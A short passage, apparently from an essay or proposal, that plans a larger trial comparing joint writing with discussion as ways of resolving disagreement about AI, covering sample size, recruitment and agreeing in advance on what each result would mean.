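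The trial would have to be much larger than the 2023 project. If the distances have a standard deviation of 1, researchers would need about 63 pairs in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between joint writing and discussion at the usual 5% significance level. That is 252 people for those two conditions. Finding that many willing AI experts would be hard. Rahman and colleagues started with 650 people to find 68 with suitable beliefs, and a first trial could screen members of the public for strong views on AI in the same way. The results might not apply to experts, who know more of the arguments and have reputations to protect.

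The two camps should agree beforehand on what each outcome would mean. If joint writing did no better than discussion, organisers could write the questions themselves and have opponents discuss them. If discussion did no better than writing out the opponent's view in private, organisers might not need to bring the opponents together.
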